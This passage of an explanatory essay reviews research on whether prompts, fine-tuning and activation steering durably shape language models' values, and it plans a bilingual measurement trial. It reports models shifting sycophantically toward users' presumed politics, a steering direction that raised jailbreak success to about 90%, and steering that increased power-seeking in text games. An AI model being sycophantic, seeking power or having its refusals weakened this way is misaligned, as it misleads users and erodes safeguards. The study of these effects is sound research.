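Measuring whether a prompt's effect lasts requires comparing it with a control at the same point in the conversation. Suppose the warm prompt produces encouragement in 80% of first replies and 70% of fortieth replies, while the control rises from 50% to 65% as the model gets chattier. The effect has then fallen from 30 percentage points to 5. The user's messages should be the same under both prompts, because a user who gets warm replies may write back more warmly and keep the model warm.

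### When the user pulls the other way

A prompt can change a model's position without making that position harder for a user to shift. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* by asking five models to comment on 450 news items about policy. The system prompt could assign the model a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, or none. It could also describe the user's political type, and the user's message could state an opinion. The researchers tested every combination. Three labelling models scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

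The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in the scores, and for three models it mattered more than the user's identity. Fu and colleagues then calculated how much adding information about the user changed each comment when the persona stayed the same. Whether the model had a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in the size of that change.

In the bakery case, suppose a founder's demand for bluntness lowers encouragement from 80% to 60% under the warm prompt, and from 50% to 30% under the control. The warm prompt still adds 30 points, but the founder takes away 20 either way. A prompt that helped the adviser hold its ground would make the drop smaller:

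resistance = drop under control − drop under treatment

Here it is 20 − 20 = 0.

The 1.3% figure somewhat understates how much the persona mattered. A quarter of the conditions included no information about the user, so the movement there was zero by definition, whatever the persona. The average movement with and without a persona would be easier to interpret. The personas also described political types, and a prompt that told the model to keep its position might work better. On the other hand, the pressure was mild because each user sent only one message, and Fu and colleagues expect longer conversations to produce larger shifts.

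How far a model moves also depends on the type of pressure. Without a persona, all 13 models in the wider study moved towards the politics they associated with the user's description, even when the user stated no opinion. Models that moved more in response to descriptions tended to move less in response to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved by up to 9 points towards the presumed views of right-leaning users but away from opinions that users stated, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made it look independent.

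### Does training do better?

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples, might change behaviour more reliably than a prompt. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to give the lowest rating to survey statements about one value and their usual ratings to the rest. They trained control models on the same statements with no ratings changed. They then showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer had recently got out of debt and refused a friend a large loan. A model that places less weight on security should judge the refusal more harshly.

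Training against security, achievement, self-direction, benevolence or universalism shifted all three models' verdicts in the expected direction. Training against power clearly worked on only one model. Training against conformity failed on all three, although it had changed their survey answers. Conformity was also hard to steer with prompts in free text, so the difficulty may lie partly in the value or in how researchers measure it. Nie and colleagues compared their method with two other technical interventions but not with a prompt, so their results don't show that training transfers better than prompting.

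Anthropic has reported mixed results on whether trained values transfer to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the models' results on it but not in separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, said that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Trained values therefore need to be tested for transfer just as prompted ones do.

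### The role-play objection

Personas change what models say about themselves more reliably than what they do, and the effects fade towards the model's usual behaviour. This partly supports the view that a model told to be someone who loves power plays the role without adopting its values, so steering experiments show only that models can follow instructions. Slama and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier studies, which told models how to act and so could not separate instruction-following from the models' own preferences.

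One reply to the objection that a prompted model is only playing a part is that its behaviour still affects users. A founder who signs a lease after hearing only praise from a model is no better off if the model was playing a part. The model may also be playing a part when it has no prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that the standard assistant is a vaguely specified fictional character, which training only partly fills in. The standard assistant's manner also drifts, so drift alone can't show that a prompted value is less real than a default one. Finding out whether it is would take evidence from inside the model.

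The reply is enough for a developer who only needs the adviser to sound warm about business plans. But the claim about character also covers situations the prompt doesn't describe, and the objection can be tested there. If the model is playing a warm adviser, it may speak warmly where people would expect that character to and revert to its default elsewhere. An experimenter could ask it to build the founder's cash-flow spreadsheet and see whether the warmth disappears, appears in a few helpful notes, or turns into optimistic sales figures.

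## Evidence from inside the model

Asking the warm adviser for a spreadsheet tests the role-play objection using only the model's output. If a developer has published a model's parameters, researchers can also examine its internal computations. The model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main test model in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, each list has 3,584 numbers.

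To find how a value shows up in these numbers, researchers collect replies that express it and replies that don't, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

direction = average activation with the value − average activation without it

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the lists for encouraging replies average (4, 1) and those for other replies average (1, 1), the direction for encouragement is the difference, (3, 0). Researchers can add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes a new reply. If the reply becomes more encouraging, the direction can cause encouragement and isn't just correlated with it.

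### Two directions for each value

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses this method to test whether a prompted value works like one the model expresses unprompted. The researchers took 26,334 opening messages that people sent to chatbots. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the model answered these messages with an empty system prompt and with one that told it to prioritize the value. The researchers drew the value prompt at random from 500 versions combining five templates with 100 definitions each. GPT-4o-mini then marked which replies expressed the value.

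This gave two directions per value. The unprompted direction comes from comparing replies written with the empty prompt, so it reflects what the model learned in training. The prompted direction comes from comparing replies written under the value prompts.

Neither comparison isolates the value. The paper's example for achievement contrasts a reply about getting a higher salary, which expresses the value, with one about not measuring one's worth by productivity, which doesn't. The replies also differ in topic, which confounds the comparison. In the prompted set, a reply that lacks the value has often also failed to follow the instruction, so the prompted direction probably mixes the value with instruction-following.

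The labels depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of 300 items, but it also varied the definitions in the prompts and judged some of the later tests, so any quirk in how it interprets a value could affect every stage.

The two directions for a value overlapped. To see what each contributes alone, the researchers removed the part of the prompted direction (p) that lies along the unprompted one (u):

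remainder = p − (p·u / u·u) × u

If u is (3, 0) and p is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2). They did the same in reverse for the unprompted direction.

### What happens when researchers add them

The researchers added each direction at every token, in a single layer. They chose the greatest strength that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by fewer than 5 points. The table shows how far the target value's score rose in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values. The questionnaire is the PVQ, scored from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o scored free-text answers to the same items from 0 to 10.

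| Direction added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, English | Free text, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.86 | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Unprompted remainder | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The prompted direction raised the English questionnaire score by about half the length of the scale, but the free-text score by only a ninth. The questionnaire figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the PVQ to choose which layer to change.

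On the questionnaire, the prompted remainder kept much more of its effect than the unprompted remainder did. In Qwen's free text, both kept about half. Llama 3.1 8B showed the asymmetry in free text too. With a weaker push, its prompted remainder kept 43% of the effect across the five languages, while its unprompted remainder kept 6%.

All the directions came from English replies, yet they also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they can't consist only of English vocabulary. However, they didn't work across languages in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unprompted direction raised the English questionnaire score by 0.80 and lowered the Korean one by 1.61.

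The researchers also tested both directions on 2,973 dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini compared how strongly the replies expressed the target value, not which action they recommended. It generally found more of the value in replies written with either direction added than in ordinary replies, though the effect was moderately weaker in other languages.

A set of text-adventure games comes closer to measuring behaviour. Adding the prompted direction for power raised Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking score by 11.3% and its score for ethical violations by 12.3%. The unprompted direction raised them less, by 6.6% and 9.0%. The prompted and unprompted directions for benevolence each lowered both scores. The changes are modest, but they show that a direction found in chat replies can affect choices in a different task.

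### What prompting adds

The overlap between the directions supports the claim that prompts steer expressed values, since a prompt that only made the model repeat certain words would be unlikely to share a direction with unprompted replies. The researchers also point to the arrangement of the shared parts, which resembles Schwartz's circle. With the values sorted into four broad groups, the fit for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But random directions scored 0.56, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears.

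Prompting also added a component that was not specific to any one value. When the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They then added the average of these differences to models given harmful requests and system prompts urging them to comply. An attack counted as successful if any of nine such system prompts got the model to comply with the request. On one set of requests, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

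The researchers conclude that prompting strengthens a general tendency to follow instructions. Their results on harmless tasks are much weaker. The strongest push raised Llama's compliance from 46% to 52% when it was asked to translate a sentence so that a person was grammatically male or female. On simple checkable instructions, such as including a keyword or using a certain format, Llama's accuracy fell from 30% to 15%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 2 percentage points. The direction may mainly weaken refusal, a possibility the researchers also raise.

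If prompts strengthen compliance in general, part of a value prompt's effect may come from telling the model to value anything at all. A control prompt that names an unrelated value would reveal this. This matters for the character claim because a value that depends on obedience may fade when the instruction has less influence, though the study didn't test this in long conversations. The study also doesn't show that an ordinary prompt about achievement makes a model more willing to help with crimes, because the researchers added the direction artificially and at high strength.

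The study also found that adding the prompted directions made models use a narrower vocabulary than adding the unprompted ones, with words like "success" for achievement. To test whether this came from the models echoing the value's name, the researchers wrote prompts that described a value only through behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks. On a measure of how widely a direction spreads its effect over the vocabulary, these prompts scored 0.159, compared with 0.141 for the original prompts and 0.313 for unprompted replies. Echoing therefore doesn't fully explain the narrower vocabulary.

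### How much of a persona a direction captures

Adding a direction shows that the direction can produce a value, but a prompt may produce the same value through a different mechanism. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, compared adding directions with prompting in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They extracted directions for three parts of an empathetic reply: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the situation and asking questions. They then gave the models personas such as "a cynical person", which lowered Llama's score for acknowledging feelings by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 2.

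Only about 3% of the personas' effect on the activations, measured by squared distance, lay along the three directions. That is still well above chance, since three random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would capture less than 0.1% of an evenly spread change. A small part of the change in activations could also cause most of the change in the model's responses. But the personas clearly altered much more than these measures of empathy, which is a reason to look for side effects.

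The directions also had side effects. Adding the direction for questions raised Llama's score for questions by 0.57 and lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23, possibly because the questions took up space in the reply. Adding a direction at constant strength also imitates a prompt only crudely. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that varying the strength from one activation to the next brought models closer to the intended trait, and that the best such methods outperformed prompting.

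### The default assistant

The role-play objection contrasts a prompted character with the model's usual one. *The Assistant Axis* looks for that usual character in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's default replies. A model's position along the resulting direction, called the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its default manner.

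A persona prompt can leave much of that manner in place. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A test of the character claim could therefore check whether a persona changes only the model's advice or also who it says it is.

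A model's default persona also seems to draw on human characters. When the researchers added the axis to models not yet trained as assistants, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits the view that an unprompted model is also playing a character.

The axis measures distance from the default rather than values. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved Qwen about equally far, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A model's position also depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that, in one conversation, the axis seemed to represent the user while Qwen was reading the user's messages, and the assistant persona appeared only while Qwen was writing. If this holds more widely, the model may rebuild a prompted character for each reply.

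Researchers can stabilize the default by preventing a model's position on the axis from falling below a set minimum. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four tests of ability.

That floor may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the gap, because the similarity between two runs in the same language was 0.97 for English and 0.89 for Swahili. The default in all 30 other languages fell below the English floor, so the intervention would alter even ordinary replies. A direction that works in Spanish and French may fail in languages with less training data. No human checked the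 translations, so poor wording could account for some of the difference.

### The chat template and a random push

Models can describe themselves differently even when the system prompt and the question stay the same. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of fixed markers that show whose turn it is. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters about themselves, with and without the template. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" and 1% claimed feelings or experiences. Without it, disclaimers fell to 36% of replies and claims of feelings or experiences rose to 15%.

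Chat products apply the template automatically, so their users wouldn't see this change. But experimenters who send plain text to one model and templated text to another could mistake a difference in format for a difference in character. Without the template's markers, a model may also treat a question about itself as the start of a story or poem, as when Gemma 2 9B described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

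Maczan extracted a direction for disclaimers in three of the models. Adding this direction without the template brought disclaimers back to at least the level seen with the template. To check whether any change of that size would affect the replies, Maczan also added a random direction of the same length. The random direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points in Qwen.

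| Model, with template | No push | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, less than the random push did, so that drop is poor evidence that the direction controls disclaimers. The 30-point rise from adding it is better evidence, because the random push lowered the rate. One random direction may be unusual, so an experimenter should try several and compare the effect with the range they produce. *Many Are My Names* (2026) takes a related precaution when measuring movement between the assistant and its personas, using random features to estimate how much movement would occur passively and subtracting that amount.

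These controls require changing a model's activations. Outsiders can't do that with closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, so they can study only what those models write. The open models in these studies are much smaller or older, and a direction that steers a 7-billion-parameter model may have no close counterpart in a model people now use for advice.

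## A trial that could show steering, worked through

This hypothetical trial uses only what a model writes, so it would also work on a closed model such as Claude. It tests whether a system-prompt request for rigour moves replies along Anthropic's warmth/rigour axis, and whether it does so equally in English and Hindi. These languages make the test demanding because Claude's replies lean towards rigour in English and are warmest in Hindi.

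### The effect and the axis

The experimenters first write down the effect they want to estimate, which is the mean difference in axis score between replies under a rigour prompt and replies under a control prompt. The estimate covers one version of one model and the opening messages of conversations that leave room for values. They want this figure for each of the two languages, and the difference between the languages. The main control prompt asks for an unrelated value, curiosity, so that the effect of naming any value at all isn't counted as an effect of rigour.

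They also have to fix the axis in advance. If they built it from the trial's own replies, much of the variation it captured would come from the prompts, so the weights should come from other conversations, such as Anthropic's. Since both replies in a comparison answer the same message, the expected frequency of each value is the same for both and drops out:

score difference = Σ w × (x under the rigour prompt − x under the control prompt)

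Choosing the axis after seeing the results would tend to exaggerate the effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changes a model's other behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points. It fell by 12 points on new self-interest questions that Kaplan wrote afterwards. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a measure because it showed a large effect.

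The experimenters divide both languages' effects by the same σ, calculated from all the control replies together. If they used the spread of each language's own scores instead, a language with less varied replies would seem easier to steer. They also set 0.1σ as the smallest effect worth detecting, which is a little over a third of the 0.27σ difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on this axis.

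A reply's score can move towards rigour just because the reply drops its encouragement, so the experimenters report the labels at each end of the axis separately. They also recalculate the score without "Rigor", one of the labels with the most weight in Anthropic's axis, in case the labelling model assigns it to any reply that repeats the prompt's wording.

### Opening messages and simulated users

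The experimenters draw 2,000 opening messages at random, half from English conversations and half from Hindi ones, and translators put each message into the other language. Without translation, a weaker effect in Hindi might only mean that Hindi speakers asked about different things. Comparing original messages with translated ones shows whether translation affects the result. The system prompt stays in English and includes an instruction to reply in the user's language.

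Replaying logged messages works only for the first turn. Suppose the original model told the bakery's founder that the rent was high, and the founder wrote back, "What would be reasonable?" If the model in the trial praises the menu and doesn't mention the rent, the founder's logged reply makes no sense.

The experimenters could replay the logged replies as well, but then another model's words become part of the conversation. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call other software during a conversation, uses fixed histories and notes the drawback that later answers may copy the style of earlier ones. A model that reads three warm replies may continue warmly regardless of its system prompt. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) likewise limits its estimates from users' logs to single turns.

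For longer conversations, a second language model can play the founder. It gets a fixed set of facts and goals, doesn't see the system prompt, and replies to whatever the adviser writes. This lets the experimenters measure the effect at turn 10 or 40 and have the founder argue back. But the results also depend on how the simulated founder behaves. If it responds to criticism more meekly than a real founder would, the adviser's rigour may last longer in the trial than it would in real use.

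Researchers can check simulated users, but the usual checks cover simpler things. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), researchers read 2,345 simulated messages. Of the messages meant to pass on task information, 98.6% did so, and every message fitted the reply before it. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated and real users on measures such as how many turns they take and whether they state all their requirements at once.

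Small choices in the simulation can also change scores. In *TurnFlow* (2026), models scored 7.0 points higher when the simulated user gave information in a fixed way than when a language model decided how to phrase it. The main trial therefore stops at the first reply, and simulated conversations form a smaller second stage.

### The prompts and their wordings

The model answers every message in a fresh conversation under each of four kinds of prompt, which ask for rigour, curiosity, warmth, or something neutral such as British spelling. It also answers every message under the curiosity prompt again, for a total of 20,000 replies (2,000 messages × 2 languages × 5 runs). The two sets of curiosity replies should differ only by chance, so a clear gap would mean something is wrong with the procedure. Kaplan ran this kind of null test on 40 combinations of model and settings, and the 95% interval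 excluded zero in two of them, as chance would predict.

The trial also needs a prompt that should work, because otherwise a null result could mean only that the measure is insensitive. For this check, Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers. Here the experimenters could tell the model to list every unsupported claim and offer no praise on a few hundred messages.

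To get a realistic range of wordings, the researchers ask 20 people who write system prompts to each write one request for rigour. They then replace the value words to make matching requests for curiosity and warmth. They randomly assign each message one of the 20 sentence patterns, with 100 messages per pattern, and use that pattern for all three value prompts.

This treats the wordings as a sample, just like the messages. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) borrow a term from psychology, the "fixed-effect fallacy", for treating a random sample of stimuli or outputs as if it were fixed. They asked for uses of a plastic bottle with ten prompts, some of which differed only in wording. The prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 4% in how many there were.

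How much wording matters can vary even for one outcome and one model. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 three prompts with the same information in different words. The model's score for simulating participants varied by 1.3 points in one psychology study and 13.3 in another. The experimenters therefore can't assume that another study's estimate of wording effects applies to their trial.

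### Labels that don't depend on the prompt

Each labelling model sees one user message and one reply at a time, in random order, and never sees the system prompt. Knowing the prompt could bias its value labels, and its explanations might not reveal the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar problem by asking six models which of two texts was better, with an invented date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other. For pairs of creative texts, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

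A reply can also give the prompt away, for instance by opening with "To be rigorous about this". The experimenters have another model delete sentences that refer to the instructions, using the same rule for every prompt. They then label the replies both with and without those sentences. Some hints will remain, because a reply that really is more rigorous suggests a prompt that asked for rigor. The experimenters can check the effect of such hints on a few hundred replies with a test from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), in which they tell the labelling model the true prompt, a false one or something meaningless. If its value labels shift to match the false prompt, hints in the text could be biasing the main results.

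A labelling model still has its own preferences when the prompt is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models that ranked medical answers favoured their own answers even when the model names were hidden, and showing the names slightly reduced the bias. The labelling models should therefore come from different companies than the model being tested.

It is also better to use several judge models. When Kaplan had one model label the same replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, but a model can repeat its own mistakes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three models that rated the safety of replies. Differences between these judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In the trial, a judge that gives too much weight to signs of rigour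 would inflate the effect, but one that overrates every reply equally would not.

Nobody seems to have found an ideal wording for the labelling instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of such prompts, including length and the role they assign, and none consistently raised agreement between models. So the experimenters use several versions of the instructions and average the results.

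### Checking the labels in Hindi

Labelling models may be less reliable in Hindi than in English. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models in 25 languages and found poor consistency across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers had compared the model's judgments with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the check is least needed.

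Errors that are equally common under every prompt can still distort a comparison between languages. For a single label:

measured effect = true effect × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of replies expressing the value that the labelling model correctly labels, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other replies that it labels by mistake. Suppose the rigour prompt raises the share of replies that ask for evidence by 20 percentage points in both English and Hindi. Suppose also that the labelling model's false-alarm rate is 5% in both languages, but its hit rate is 95% in English and 75% in Hindi. The measured effect will be 18 points in English and 14 in Hindi, so the prompt will seem to work less well in Hindi.

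To detect this, two native speakers of each language label 300 replies drawn from all the conditions, without seeing the system prompts or the machine's labels. If half of those replies express the value, a hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This is enough precision to detect the gap in this example, but it could miss a gap of 5 points. How often the two speakers agree also shows whether the label has a clear meaning in that language.

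### How many conversations

The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1σ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. On the usual normal approximation, the effect then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. If each prompt gets different messages:

n per prompt = 2 × 2.8² / 0.1² = 1,568

Giving both prompts the same messages reduces this number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference within each pair, because items that score high in one condition tend to score high in the other. If the correlation between paired scores is ρ:

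n pairs = 2 × (1 − ρ) × 2.8² / 0.1²

| Comparison | Number needed to detect 0.1σ |
|---|---|
| Two prompts, different messages | 1,568 conversations per prompt |
| Two prompts, same messages, ρ = 0.2 | 1,254 pairs |
| Two prompts, same messages, ρ = 0.5 | 784 pairs |
| Two prompts, same messages, ρ = 0.8 | 314 pairs |
| Difference in effect between two languages, ρ = 0.5 | 1,568 pairs in each language |

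Comparing the effects in English and Hindi requires four times as many pairs in total as estimating a single effect, because each language's estimate has its own error and needs its own pairs. Somewhat fewer would be enough if a message and its translation tend to show similar effects.

Extra replies to the same message help less than extra messages. Suppose 80% of the variance in the paired differences comes from the randomness of individual replies. Two replies per prompt would cut the number of messages needed from 784 to 470, but the model would have to write 940 pairs of replies. This is worthwhile mainly when messages are scarce. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

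More conversations also can't make up for having too few wordings. A simplified version of Messing's formula, with ρ = 0.5 and everything in units of σ, gives:

standard error = √(1/n + τ²/V)

Here n is the number of pairs, V is the number of wordings, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings. If τ is 0.05σ, five wordings leave a standard error of 0.05σ/√5 = 0.022σ, even with a million conversations. With five wordings and 784 pairs, the chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1σ falls from 80% to about 66%. The planned 20 wordings and 2,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.025σ in each language, small enough to detect an average effect of 0.07σ.

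An analysis that treats all the pairs as independent will miss this source of error. With five wordings and 2,000 pairs, it would give a standard error of 0.022σ instead of the correct 0.032σ. Clustered standard errors address this by allowing for groups of related observations. Miller found that they were three times as large as ordinary ones on one reading test. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that they are too small when there are few groups, so a trial with five wordings would be hard to analyse properly as well as imprecise.

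The 0.05σ used for τ is a guess. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where most of the variation comes from, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations in which pilots were usually too small to estimate variation between groups precisely. If τ were 0.1σ, 20 wordings would leave the same 0.022σ error that five leave when τ is 0.05σ. Writing another 20 prompts takes little work, so it makes sense to plan for 0.1σ.

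If the trial finds no significant difference between the languages, that won't show that the prompt works equally well in both. Kaplan handles such cases with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With 2,000 pairs per language, and assuming that each wording's quirks are the same in both, that interval extends 0.052σ on either side of the estimate. If the measured difference were 0.03σ, the interval would run from −0.02σ to 0.08σ, and the experimenters could say that the effects are equal to within 0.1σ. If it were 0.06σ, they couldn't say this, because the interval would reach 0.11σ.

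### Registering the analysis

Replies are so easy to generate that a researcher can try dozens of prompts and settings and report only the one that worked. Lin therefore thinks it especially important to register analyses in advance. Messing cites a re-analysis of studies that used models to label data. Changing the labelling model or its prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses, and someone who chose these settings dishonestly could have reversed the sign of 68% of the significant effects.

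Before collecting any replies, the experimenters deposit the axis weights, the value of σ, every prompt, the labelling instructions and the main tests. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) froze its prompt files and recorded a hash of each, a code that changes if a single character changes. It also limited its main findings to the wordings it tested.

The registration names the average effect on warmth/rigour and the difference between languages as the main results. The other three axes measure side effects. Testing each of them in two languages makes six tests, which, if independent, would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm at the 5% level. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) offers, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the risk of reporting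 side effects that don't exist. To claim that there are no side effects, the experimenters need equivalence bounds here too.

The experimenters keep refusals in the analysis because a refusal also expresses values. If the rigour prompt makes the model decline more medical questions, excluding those replies would also mean comparing the prompts on different messages. The experimenters report the refusal rate for each prompt and language. If a reply fails for technical reasons, they rerun the message under the same prompt.

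A company may also update the model during the trial. Kaplan describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The experimenters use a dated version of the model if the company offers one. They also run all five conditions for a message within a few minutes, in random order, so that an update would affect them about equally.

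They record whether the model reasons before answering, because reasoning can hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and compared it with a model trained only on correct advice. The first model's share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1 percentage point lower than the second's with reasoning on and 30 points lower with it off. Prompts may not behave like fine-tuning here, but running a few hundred messages in both modes would show whether the setting matters.

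### Possible results

The table matches possible results to the four claims. Unless it says otherwise, the effect is the difference between the rigour and curiosity prompts.

| Result | What it supports | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets of curiosity replies differ clearly | No claim until the experimenters find the fault | – |
| Under the curiosity prompt, replies are warmer in Hindi than in English | Difference claim about the languages | – |
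| Rigour prompts beat the neutral text by 0.2σ, but are equivalent to curiosity prompts | Text claim | Value claim, since naming another value works as well |
| A few wordings have large effects that recur on new messages, but the average is near zero | Text claim for those wordings | Value claim |
| The average effect is 0.2σ, most wordings agree, and warmth prompts move replies the other way | Value claim for first replies | – |
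| The effect is 0.2σ in English and near zero in Hindi, even after correction for labelling errors | Value claim in English | Character claim, since the effect isn't general |
| The effect is within ±0.1σ of zero against both the curiosity and neutral prompts, though the deliberately strong prompt works | No claim of a useful effect | Steering with ordinary requests for rigour |
| Rigour prompts make replies warmer than both the curiosity and neutral prompts do | Text claim | Value claim, since the effect is in the wrong direction |
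| The effect is equal in both languages to within 0.1σ, the other axes barely move, and the effect lasts in simulated conversations and carries over to new tasks | Character claim, within the range tested | The view that the prompt changes only first replies |
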